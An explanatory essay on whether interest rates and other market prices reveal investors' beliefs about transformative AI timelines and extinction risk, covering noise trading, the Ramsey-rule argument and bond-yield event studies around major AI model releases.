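# Can market prices reveal AI timelines or AI risk, and how does noise trading limit what they show?

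## What a price can say about the future

The price of a bond, a share or a betting contract depends partly on what its buyers expect to happen, so economists often work backwards from prices to expectations. Some of them have applied this method to AI. If investors thought that AI would soon transform the economy or end humanity, long-term interest rates and other prices should reflect that belief, and so contain evidence about when such AI will arrive. But prices also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of AI, including investors' dislike of risk and noise trading (buying and selling by people who have no valid information about what an asset is worth).

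*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sorts experts on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect it early. "Paradigm shift advocates" think it needs radically new methods, which could push the date into the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for the technology but expect the economic upheaval in the 2040s or later. A 30-year US government bond bought in 2026 makes its last payment in 2056, so a scaling maximalist and a skeptic who says 2045 both expect the upheaval before the bond matures. Should the bond's price reflect that expectation?

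In an essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to bring either great riches or extinction. People who expect either outcome have little reason to save, and scarce savings push rates up. But at the end of 2022, the 30-year US interest rate after inflation was only 1.6%. They concluded that investors either gave little weight to both outcomes or were badly mistaken.

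By 23 November 2026 that rate had reached 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck.de. People who follow the bond market have mostly attributed the rise to things other than a change in investors' views about AI. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, attributed September's jump to renewed fear of inflation. Seema Shah, chief strategist at Principal Asset Management, cited budget deficits, growing bond issuance, geopolitical uncertainty, and competition for capital from AI investment, according to a second aktiencheck.de article also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026). That last factor can raise rates even if no lender expects AI to transform the world, because companies investing in AI compete with the US Treasury for the same savings. In the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age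 of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

### The basic terms

A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. If a bond pays 1 once, after h years, and costs V today, its yield is V^(−1/h) − 1, so price and yield move in opposite directions. If we treat the 30-year rates above as yields on single-payment bonds, the formula gives a price of about 62 cents at the end of 2022 for a dollar of constant purchasing power due in thirty years, and about 39 cents in November 2026. Bond traders measure changes in yield in *basis points*, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

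The *real interest rate* is the return on lending after inflation. An ordinary Treasury bond pays fixed dollar amounts, so its yield has to cover the inflation that investors expect. The 30-year bond yielded 5.234% on 25 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or *TIPS*, are US government bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices, so their yield approximates a real interest rate. Chow and colleagues note that risk premiums and differences in how easily the bonds trade make it an imperfect measure.

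Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary bonds with TIPS from 27 February to late September 2026 and found that most of the rise in ten-year yields was a rise in real yields. If investors had only expected more inflation, ordinary yields would have risen and TIPS yields would have stayed about the same. Fear of inflation could still be behind the rise in real yields, because it also makes investors expect the central bank to raise interest rates, which pushes real yields up. A rise in real yields therefore has several possible causes.

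*Transformative AI* means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. For the favourable case, Chow and colleagues borrow a more precise threshold of at least 30% growth a year. At that rate output doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) defines it more loosely as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of extinction. An *AI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which some defined level of AI arrives. The timeline for the technology can be much shorter than the one for its economic effects, and a bond's price depends on the economic effects.

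An *informed trader* acts on information about an asset's value. A *noise trader* buys or sells for some other reason, such as mood, a need for cash, a wish to hedge or a mistaken signal. Both often trade with a *market maker*, a dealer who offers to buy and sell at prices he announces and usually cannot tell which kind of trader he is facing. He raises his price when buyers outnumber sellers, because they may know something, so noise trades move prices too. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as one dollar if a company announces a certain kind of AI by a certain date.

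### Why a price is not a forecast

It is natural to read a 40-cent price for such a contract as a 40% chance. This is often a decent approximation, but it leaves something out. What investors will pay for a future payment depends on how likely it is and also on how much they will want the money when it comes. Economists capture the wanting in a *discount factor*: what a unit of consumption at a future date, in a given state of the world, is worth to investors today. As Andrews and Farboodi set out, an asset's price is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by that factor:

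price = E[discount factor × payoff]

Suppose everyone agrees that next year has a 50% chance of a boom and a 50% chance of a slump. People consume 100 this year, and will consume 120 in the boom or 96 in the slump. The value they place on an extra unit is inversely proportional to how much they consume, and they value next year's enjoyment at 96% of this year's. The discount factor is then 0.96 × 100/120 = 0.80 in the boom and 0.96 × 100/96 = 1.00 in the slump.

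| Contract | Chance of payment | Discount factor | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 in the boom | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Pays 1 in the slump | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pays 1 either way (a safe bond) | 100% | 0.90 on average | 0.90 |

The boom and the slump are equally likely, but the slump contract costs a quarter more because money is worth more when people are poorer. Rescaling the two prices to add up to 1 gives 44% for the boom and 56% for the slump. Economists call these risk-adjusted probabilities. They are people's actual beliefs, 50% for each state, reweighted by how much extra money is worth in that state.

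If the price of the boom contract rises from 0.40 to 0.48, investors may have raised the chance of a boom to 60%. Or they may still put it at 50% but expect a feeble boom that leaves consumption at 100, which raises the discount factor in that state to 0.96. Both changes give a price of 0.48, although the first is good news and the second is bad. If investors instead expect a bigger boom that raises consumption to 240, the discount factor falls to 0.40 and the price to 0.20, even though the chance of a boom is still 50%. A low price for a contract that pays out if AI brings abundance could therefore mean that investors think abundance is unlikely, or that they expect a great deal of it.

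Andrews and Farboodi give two extreme cases in which the discount factor is zero: extinction, after which no one is left to enjoy a payout, and a post-scarcity economy in which everyone can already consume without limit. If the example includes a 20% chance of extinction, leaving the boom and the slump at 40% each, the contracts fall to 0.32 and 0.40, and the bond to 0.72. The ratio between the two contracts stays at 0.8, so their relative prices don't reveal the added danger. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the ratio of two prices for payments due at the same time depends only on beliefs about worlds in which money still has value.

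A safe government bond's payment is fixed, so a change in its price must come from the discount factor. A share's price can also change because investors expect different profits, and the price alone is not enough to tell the two causes apart. Bonds are therefore easier to interpret than shares, but only to a limited extent, because the discount factor itself combines expected growth, uncertainty about growth, patience and the fear of death.

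In real markets, too, a price can differ from a forecast. On 19 November 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903% while ordinary ten-year bonds yielded 5.05%, as *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports. The two bonds would return the same amount if inflation averaged 2.15%, the difference between their yields, and commentators routinely call this difference the market's inflation forecast. Inflation was then running at 3.8% on one official measure. David Enna, who writes the site Tipswatch, thought 2.15% was a highly unlikely forecast and attributed it to that week's turmoil, according to *US-Anleihen*. Whether or not he is right about inflation, the difference also reflects what investors will pay for protection against inflation or for a bond they can sell quickly, so it isn't enough on its own to work out what inflation they expect.

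### What market efficiency does and does not claim

The *efficient market hypothesis* is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so no one can expect to profit from it. Chow and colleagues treat this as a reasonable starting assumption, and their argument relies on it. They estimated that if real rates were too low, traders could make at least a trillion dollars in the Treasury market alone, and in an efficient market someone should already have taken that profit.

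A price can be consistent with the hypothesis and still look wrong in hindsight. If a contract trades at 5 cents and the event then happens, the traders may have made no mistake, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. To show that such prices were too low, an observer would need to look at many contracts priced at 5 cents and find that the events happened much more than 5% of the time. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so no one can build such a record for it, and the case for trusting prices about it has to rest on how well prices have done on other questions.

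Even an efficient price can reflect more than the odds of an event. The slump and boom contracts above are both priced efficiently, at 0.50 and 0.40 of their payouts, but only the slump contract's price matches the true odds, and it does so by luck. Inferring a belief from a price takes a model of the discount factor, and the model can be wrong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites Eugene Fama for the general problem: every test of market efficiency also tests a model of expected returns. When the data don't fit, either the assumption of efficiency or the model could be wrong. The choice of model matters a good deal for AI. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If something like that model is right, the market in 2022 could have been efficient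 even if investors were convinced that AI was coming.

### How much a price reveals

*Price informativeness* is the share of the uncertainty about an asset's value that disappears once an observer sees its price. Write v for the value and p for the price:

informativeness = 1 − Var(v | p) / Var(v)

Here Var(v) is the variance of the value before the observer sees the price, and Var(v | p) is the variance that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means that the price reveals the value exactly, and 0 means that the observer learns nothing from it. In the simplest case, the price amounts to the value plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed, and the score is Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(noise)). If the noise has the same standard deviation as the value, seeing the price removes half of the variance. If the noise has three times the standard deviation, seeing the price removes a tenth.

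Dávila and Parlatore (2018), in *Identifying Price Informativeness*, estimated a measure that equals this share when the variables are normally distributed. For each US stock in their 1963–2017 sample, they regressed the price on current and next-period earnings to see how much it revealed about future earnings. The measure had a mean of 0.05 and a median of 0.02. At the median, the noise therefore has about 49 times the variance of what the observer wants to learn.

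Those numbers are very low, but they measure only how informative share prices are about the next period's earnings. By that standard, a price that moved on sound information about profits ten years away would count as mostly noise, so the estimates do not show that share prices are 98% nonsense. They also do not cover government bonds. They do show that a price's informativeness depends on the question, and that a reasonable price can be nearly useless for some questions. The price of a 30-year bond, for example, may contain a great deal of information about monetary policy and hardly any about AI.

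A week of large moves in AI shares or Treasury yields is weak evidence that investors have learned something. *Volatility and Informativeness* (Dávila and Parlatore, 2018) describes two opposing effects of less noise. It reduces volatility directly, but it also leads investors to trust the price more and react to it more strongly, which increases volatility. For roughly 60% of the stocks examined, the first effect is larger, so greater volatility goes with less informative prices. The paper found no stocks for which the opposite clearly held.

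### Three questions for any asset

How much a price reveals about AI depends on whether AI changes the asset's value in a known direction, whether someone can profit from correcting the price if it is wrong, and how much of the price's movement is noise.

To interpret even a perfectly efficient price, an observer first needs to know which way the prospect of transformative AI would move it. Chow and colleagues say that this prospect raises government bond yields, but the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* predicts that it lowers them. Someone who doesn't know which is right can't tell whether a low yield is evidence for or against short timelines.

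A price reflects information only if somebody can profit by trading on it. Economists call the costs and risks that hinder such trades *limits to arbitrage*. A trader may have to wait decades to be proved right, or may run out of money first, and nobody would be alive to spend the winnings from a bet on extinction. Even a successful trade may not show why the price moved. An investor who bet in late 2022 that long-term real interest rates would rise would have profited by a wide margin, before costs, whether AI or the US budget deficit caused the rise.

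The 30-year Treasury yield rose 103 basis points, from 4.632% on 27 February 2026 to 5.664% on 5 October, according to Morningstar. Some of that rise may reflect changed beliefs about AI. To find out how much, an economist has to separate the effect of those beliefs from the effects of inflation news, bond supply, the central bank's plans and noise trades, made by people who had no view on any of these.

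## The argument from interest rates to AI timelines

Chow and colleagues posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, in January 2023. That November, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, restated the argument for economists and added evidence from 89 countries. The latest version dates from June 2026, and judging by the summary that Andrews and Farboodi give of it, the core has not changed:

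1. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now.
2. People who expect to be dead later also have less reason to save now.
3. When people save less, lenders are scarce and real interest rates rise.
4. Transformative AI would bring either great riches or extinction, so investors who expected it within 30 years would push up 30-year real rates.
5. At the end of 2022 those rates were low.

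So either timelines were long or the market was badly wrong. Chow and colleagues call this argument the best existing "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning evidence that doesn't require detailed knowledge of the technology. They also say it is only one of several models a forecaster should weigh.

Several figures, not just one day's, supported the case that rates were low. The US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and was below zero in March of that year. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. A 100-year Austrian bond yielded less than 3% even though it had no inflation protection.

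### Deriving the formula

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to consume a little less this year and lend what she saves at the real rate r. Giving up a unit of consumption costs her u′(C₀), the value of a little extra consumption at this year's level. Next year she gets back e^r units. She marks this down for impatience, at a rate ρ, and for the risk δ that humanity dies out in the meantime. She values each unit that is left at u′(C₁), the worth of extra consumption at next year's level. If the interest rate is such that she is indifferent between lending a bit more and a bit less, then

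u′(C₀) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × u′(C₁)

Economists usually assume that when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra unit falls by about θ%, which means u′(C) = C^(−θ). If consumption grows at a rate g, the ratio u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) is e^(−θg). Taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + θg + δ

This is a version of the Ramsey rule. Chow and colleagues include the risk of extinction in ρ, but a separate term shows that faster growth and a higher risk of extinction both raise the real rate. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The real rates in the essay's data never exceeded 5%.

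Economists disagree about θ. The values that Chow and colleagues describe as usual run from 0.5 to 5, and the answer for 30% growth depends heavily on the choice:

| θ | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |

The formula uses continuous compounding, so the figures for 30% growth are approximate. Even the lowest is more than three times any value in the data. The effect of extinction risk doesn't depend on θ. A risk of 1% a year adds one percentage point to the rate, so perceived risk alone would have to reach about 28% a year to lift the rate from 3% to 31%.

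Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save as a precaution and a dollar is worth most to them if they turn out to be poor. Take a one-year bond, with ρ = 1% and θ = 1. If growth is certain to be 2%, the rate is 3%. A 10% chance of 30% growth raises the rate to 5.3%. Adding a 10% chance that consumption falls by a fifth lowers it to 2.4%, even though average growth is then 2.6%, higher than the original 2%. So investors who thought AI might enrich or impoverish them could push rates either way. The essay concedes that disasters people survive probably lower real rates. The argument therefore covers extinction, but not a catastrophe that leaves people alive and poor.

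### When riches might not reduce saving

The first step of the argument requires that growth make extra consumption worth less to people. Chow and colleagues discuss two ways this could fail. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone equally doesn't change the value of an extra dollar. And if the boom brings new goods that people badly want, extra money can stay valuable however much they already consume. In both cases, the prospect of abundance doesn't change real rates, but the prospect of extinction still raises them. The paper also works through models with uninsurable income risk or overlapping generations. The level of the real rate differs in those models, but faster growth still raises it.

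Inequality is a harder problem. If only a small elite expects to get rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. The essay replies first that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the elite's reluctance to save would dominate, and second that a whole economy could hardly grow by 30% without broad benefits. The second reply is weak, since output can grow that fast while most of the gain goes to the owners of capital. The first assumes that the people who stand to gain from AI also set the price of government bonds. Economists have built models in which other people set that price and AI lowers the interest rate.

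Unequal gains can also strengthen the original argument. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over wage labour and that each household's share of this automated labour will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth in advance. If AI labour is shared out in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Actual rates have not risen like this. If the model is right, investors either don't expect transformative AI soon or don't expect wealth to decide who controls it.

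### When the date is uncertain

The 31% figure applies to an economy that is already growing at 30%, or is certain to. Investors have instead faced some chance of riches or extinction at an unknown date. In the essay, Chow and colleagues put the researcher Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts into a standard growth model and concluded that real rates should have been substantially higher. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050 in her 2020 analysis and 2040 in her 2022 update.

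A simpler calculation, which appears in neither the essay nor the paper, shows how large the effect should be. It uses the two extreme cases from Andrews and Farboodi, in which extinction or unlimited abundance makes a future payment worthless to investors today. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in h years, and that investors put the chance of either outcome before then at p. Let r₀ be the yield that the bond would have if p were zero. The bond's price is then

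V = (1 − p) × e^(−r₀h)

and its yield is

r = r₀ − ln(1 − p)/h

The second term is what beliefs about AI add:

| Chance of riches or extinction before the bond pays | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

These numbers are much smaller than 31%. If investors thought there was a 50% chance that money would be worthless within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by only 2.3 percentage points. A 20% chance would add less than one point, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

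Shorter bonds are a better test of short timelines. A given chance of losing the payment adds three times as much to a 10-year yield as to a 30-year yield, because the buyer has a third of the time to earn the compensation. Shorter bonds also help distinguish between expected dates that both fall within the life of a 30-year bond. A 10-year bond bought in 2026 pays out in 2036, so someone who expects the upheaval by 2032 has reason to pay less for it, but someone who expects it in the 2040s does not.

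If a bond makes a single payment in year 30, extinction in year 5 and extinction in year 29 have the same effect on its value, because either way nobody is left to collect. The timing of an economic boom matters a good deal, because consumption takes time to grow. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth jumps from 2% to 30% before a 30-year bond pays out, and θ = 1. If the jump comes 20 years before the payment, the yield rises by the full 2.3 points. The rise is 2.0 points if the jump comes ten years before, but only 0.7 if it comes two years before, because two years of explosive growth make people only about 70% richer and the payment is still valuable to them. Actual bonds also pay interest along the way, and if the change comes late, most of those payments arrive before it. Low 30-year yields are therefore weaker evidence against a boom in the 2050s than against one in the 2030s.

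### Evidence that expected growth raises real rates

The argument assumes that the link between growth and interest rates holds outside the models. Earlier studies often found a modest or even negative relationship. According to Andrews and Farboodi, those studies used shorter-term rates, other stand-ins for expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates can mislead because when a central bank raises them to fight inflation, it also slows the economy temporarily, so high rates coincide with low growth. This effect should fade over ten years or more.

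Chow and colleagues first compared the year-end yields of inflation-linked bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. A line fitted to the ten-year data links the American real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 to average growth of 2.6% over the next decade, and the British yield of −0.2% to growth of 0.7%. The pattern is suggestive but rests on little independent data. The American series starts in 1999 and the growth figures end in 2022, so there are only four American year-end observations at the 20-year horizon, and those four share 17 of their 20 years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and also note that growth in the four countries moves together.

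Chow and colleagues' second, larger body of evidence uses surveys by Consensus Economics, a firm that regularly asks professional forecasters for their ten-year expectations of growth and inflation. The surveys they used cover 89 countries over about 30 years. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds where a country had them, and elsewhere by subtracting forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that each government would default. They examined whether real rates were higher when forecasters expected more growth, and whether the two rose and fell together.

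Every estimate was positive, and nearly all were statistically significant. A one-point rise in expected growth was associated with a rise of 0.2 to 1 point in the real rate, averaging 0.53. In the simplest theory, this number is θ. At the average estimate, a move from 2% to 30% growth would raise real rates by about 15 points instead of 28, and at the lowest by a little over 5. Either increase would be easy to notice. But both figures are extrapolated from much smaller changes. Forecasters' ten-year expectations move by fractions of a point, and the main regressions exclude cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between surveys.

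In the same regressions, changes in expected growth accounted for between 1% and 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. This share is the same if the regression is reversed, so knowing how a country's real rate changed removes at most about a tenth of the uncertainty about how its expected growth changed. Chow and colleagues respond that transformative AI would be a large enough shock to outweigh everything else that affects real rates. That is reasonable if investors are nearly sure transformative AI is coming, but much less so if they give it a 10% or 20% chance, which would add at most one or two percentage points to real rates.

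They also conclude that the level of real rates was low, although their best evidence is about changes in rates. When they compared levels, the fitted line for inflation-linked bonds gave a real rate of about −1% for a country with expected growth of 2%, whereas the Ramsey rule with any positive impatience gives a positive rate. They acknowledge that imperfect adjustments for default risk make the levels imprecise, so they put more trust in the changes. The data are therefore a poor guide to what a normal real rate would have been in 2022.

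The surveys also don't show that expected growth causes high rates, since something else could move both. The 2023 paper was meant to test for causation using news about patents, which should change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates. Chow and colleagues say in the introduction that their regressions confirm the link, but the section on patents contains no results, only a sentence claiming the finding and the words "In progress." In the abstract of a December 2024 version, reprinted in the blog post *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), they still claim that growth expectations cause higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version more cautiously, as finding a positive correlation.

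### Evidence that fear of death reduces saving

There is less evidence for the second step, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk of extinction has changed over time. The essay and the paper rely mainly on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

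These studies support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't measure interest rates. Expecting extinction could well reduce saving more than expecting one's own early death does, because a dying parent may still save for her children, while extinction would leave no heirs to save for.

The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war, on which the two texts conflict. The essay cites a few papers in which people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. The 2023 paper reports the opposite for a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and for American saving during the Cold War, but then reports a negative correlation across 19 rich countries. Some of this inconsistency may be a drafting error. Even consistent evidence would be hard to use, because a nuclear war that people expect to survive is different from extinction.

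### Real rates since 2022

Long-term real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues wrote the essay. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.06% to 2.36% in the year to 13 July 2026, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), which republishes the US Treasury's daily figures. By November, ten-year TIPS yielded 2.90% and the 30-year real rate had passed 3% (see the previous section).

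| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | below −1% | below 0% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| July 2025 | 2.06% | |
| July 2026 | 2.36% | |
| November 2026 | 2.90% | 3.19% |

None of these figures is close to 31%, or even to 16%. A ten-year yield of 2.90% corresponds to growth of about 4% a year on the line that Chow and colleagues fitted to the four countries. Growth at that rate for a decade would be remarkable for the United States but not explosive.

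A 30-year yield of about 3% does not prove that investors have dismissed transformative AI. Suppose that investors gave no weight to riches or extinction at the end of 2022, and that changed beliefs about AI explain the whole rise in the yield since then. The implied chance of riches or extinction is then about 12% within ten years and 37% within thirty. AI surely explains less of the rise than this calculation assumes. The same calculation with the July yield gives only 7% within ten years, and it is hard to believe that investors raised that figure to 12% in four months when market commentators were talking about inflation and deficits.

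The formula can also show what a person's own timeline implies about the rest of the economy. Someone who puts the chance of riches or extinction within ten years at 50%, and thinks investors agree, has to attribute 6.9 percentage points of the ten-year yield to AI. Since the yield is only 2.9%, all other influences combined would have to justify a real rate of about −4%, far below even that of the British bond of 2021. Such a low rate is very hard to believe, which supports the essay's claim that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less, at least for investors who are fairly confident of them.

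The essay's argument is much weaker against AI within 30 years than against AI within ten. If investors put the chance of AI within 30 years at 50%, AI accounts for 2.3 points of the 30-year yield, and other influences have to account for the remaining 0.8% or so. That is not unusual, since the long-run average of the ten-year real yield is 0.99%, according to YCharts. At the end of 2022 the remainder was lower, at −0.7%, but the 30-year yield itself had been below zero that March.

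### Why real rates rose

If the argument's premises hold, low rates are evidence against short timelines, because short timelines would have made rates high. High rates are weaker evidence for short timelines, because many other things can raise rates. In 2022, for example, the 30-year real rate rose by more than 1.6 percentage points between March and December, roughly as much as in the following four years, while the Federal Reserve was raising its policy rate to bring down inflation. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November.

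AI can raise rates even if no one expects 30% growth. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes at length a speech in which the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two ways this could happen. Businesses could invest heavily to use the technology, which would raise demand for capital, and households that expect higher wages could save less. The drop in saving is a mild version of the mechanism in Chow and colleagues' argument. Barr said that higher productivity had led him to raise his long-run estimate of interest rates "modestly". But Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

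The other popular explanation for the rise in long-term yields is government borrowing. In *Dollar Downgrade*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff observed that the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields did not suggest higher inflation expectations, and attributed the rise to investors turning away from long-dated US debt. If he is right, part of the rise is a *term premium*, the extra compensation investors receive for holding long bonds, and has little to do with expectations of growth or death.

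Christensen and Rudebusch tried to remove the term premium and then test the rival explanations. They studied the *natural rate of interest*, or r*, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. They used four statistical models, each based on daily TIPS prices, to estimate the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. On average across the models, the natural rate rose by 116 basis points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to 30 September 2025. Surveys of forecasters and of Federal Reserve officials show a similar rise, so it is probably not an artifact of the method.

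They then added up the changes that occurred within three days around particular kinds of news, and set the changes on all other days to zero. If news about deficits had driven the rise, most of it should have occurred around that news. It did not:

| Days counted | Average change in the natural rate |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 basis points |
| Around 52 pieces of news about the federal budget | +23 |
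| Around 26 releases of major AI models | −28 |
| Around meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee | −23 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Christensen and Rudebusch think this is probably an overestimate, because they counted a broad range of events as budget news. The share is surprisingly small, given that the official ten-year-ahead projection of federal debt rose by about 20% of GDP over the period. Natural rates also seem to have risen in many other countries, which makes American deficits less convincing as the only explanation.

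The figure for the Federal Reserve was unexpected for a different reason. Between 1997 and the pandemic, nearly all of the long decline in ten-year Treasury yields happened around its policy meetings, perhaps because investors looked to the Fed for guidance on long-run rates. If they still did, they might have reacted to news about AI and deficits at those meetings instead of when it broke. Since 2020, however, rates have tended to fall around the meetings and rise the rest of the time.

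The decline in rates around AI releases is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which each impressive model raises expected growth and pushes rates up. AI may still have contributed to the rise in the natural rate. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that investors may change their minds gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours and the slow spread of the technology, and a three-day window would miss this. But AI cannot explain all of the rise, because most of it happened between 2021 and 2023, and public interest in AI was low until ChatGPT appeared.

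If we ignore the few days with more than one kind of event, the natural rate rose by about 144 basis points on days with no budget news, no major AI release and no Federal Reserve meeting. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. The probability calculation needs a value for r₀, the yield that would prevail without AI. The natural rate is very close to r₀, and economists cannot yet explain why it moved by more than a percentage point. By comparison, a 26% chance of riches or extinction within 30 years would add one point to a 30-year yield, and a 10% chance within ten years would add one point to a ten-year yield.

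## What bond yields did when AI models were released

Long-term interest rates depend on deficits, inflation, central banks and much else, so their level is an imprecise measure of what investors think about AI. Changes in rates when AI news arrives may be more informative. An *event study* compares price changes around the dates when a certain kind of news arrived with price changes at other times. Andrews and Farboodi did this for US government bonds and major AI model releases, and found that long-term yields fell around the releases. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, yields should instead rise if new models persuade investors that riches or extinction are closer.

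Andrews and Farboodi first circulated the paper in July 2025, with data on model releases from 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 version covers about twice as many releases and uses a different statistical method.

### Dates, windows and overlaps

They chose government bonds because changes in their prices, unlike changes in share prices, must come from the discount factor (see the first section). Each yield is for a bond with a single payment and comes from curves that the Federal Reserve fits to bond prices every day. Maturities range from one to thirty years for ordinary Treasuries and from two to twenty years for TIPS.

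The sample contains 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models. The first is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the last is 11 December 2025, when it released GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi picked these companies because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's choices between pairs of answers. They preferred releases to events more directly linked to company finances, such as earnings announcements.

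Changes in yields were measured over two windows, one from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, and the other from 30 before to 30 after. The windows start early because some outsiders see a model before the public does. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release.

Many of the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days come to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the sample. For example, 6 August 2025 was the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, so a simple average would count that day's change in yields twice. Andrews and Farboodi instead adopted a regression that Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, had used to extend their 2025 results:

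change in yield on day t = Σ α_j + ε_t

The sum has one term for each release whose window includes day t. The subscript j counts trading days since that release and is negative before it, and ε is everything else that moved yields that day. With the short window, the change on 6 August is α₁ + α₋₁ + ε. Adding up the α's across the window gives the total change associated with a typical release.

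### Separating a reaction from luck

Bond yields move a lot in six weeks for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fall around the 30 release dates could be a coincidence. Andrews and Farboodi used two methods to measure how likely that was.

For the *permutation test*, they drew 5,000 random sets of placebo release dates, each with the real number of dates in every calendar year, and ran the regression on every set. If yields have nothing to do with AI releases, the real dates should look like another random set. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the real one. If 97 of the 5,000 placebo sets had shown a larger fall, the p-value would be 2 × 98/5,001, or about 0.039. The doubling allows for an equally extreme rise. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and marginally significant if it is below 0.10.

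The permutation test assumes that companies release models at random times within a year, which is doubtful because one company's release may prompt its rivals to release sooner. The *time-shift test* avoids this assumption by keeping the real release dates. Andrews and Farboodi slid the history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days and counted how many of the 398 misaligned histories showed a larger fall than the real one. Shifts of similar length, such as 100 and 101 days, give nearly the same answer, so the comparisons are not independent. To allow for this, the formula divides the count by 200 instead of 399. The test still assumes that daily changes in yields followed the same statistical pattern throughout. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it excludes the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

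Andrews and Farboodi tested seven maturities of ordinary Treasuries and five of TIPS. If the twelve tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give a p-value below 0.05 by luck would be 46%. Yields tend to move together, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. They therefore compared the largest of the twelve real changes with the largest of the twelve in each placebo set, which gives a single corrected p-value for each test and window.

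### How far yields fell

Yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. In the permutation test with the short window, the fall was significant for every Treasury and TIPS maturity of five years or more, but not for one-year Treasuries.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
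|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 encouraging | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 disappointing | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

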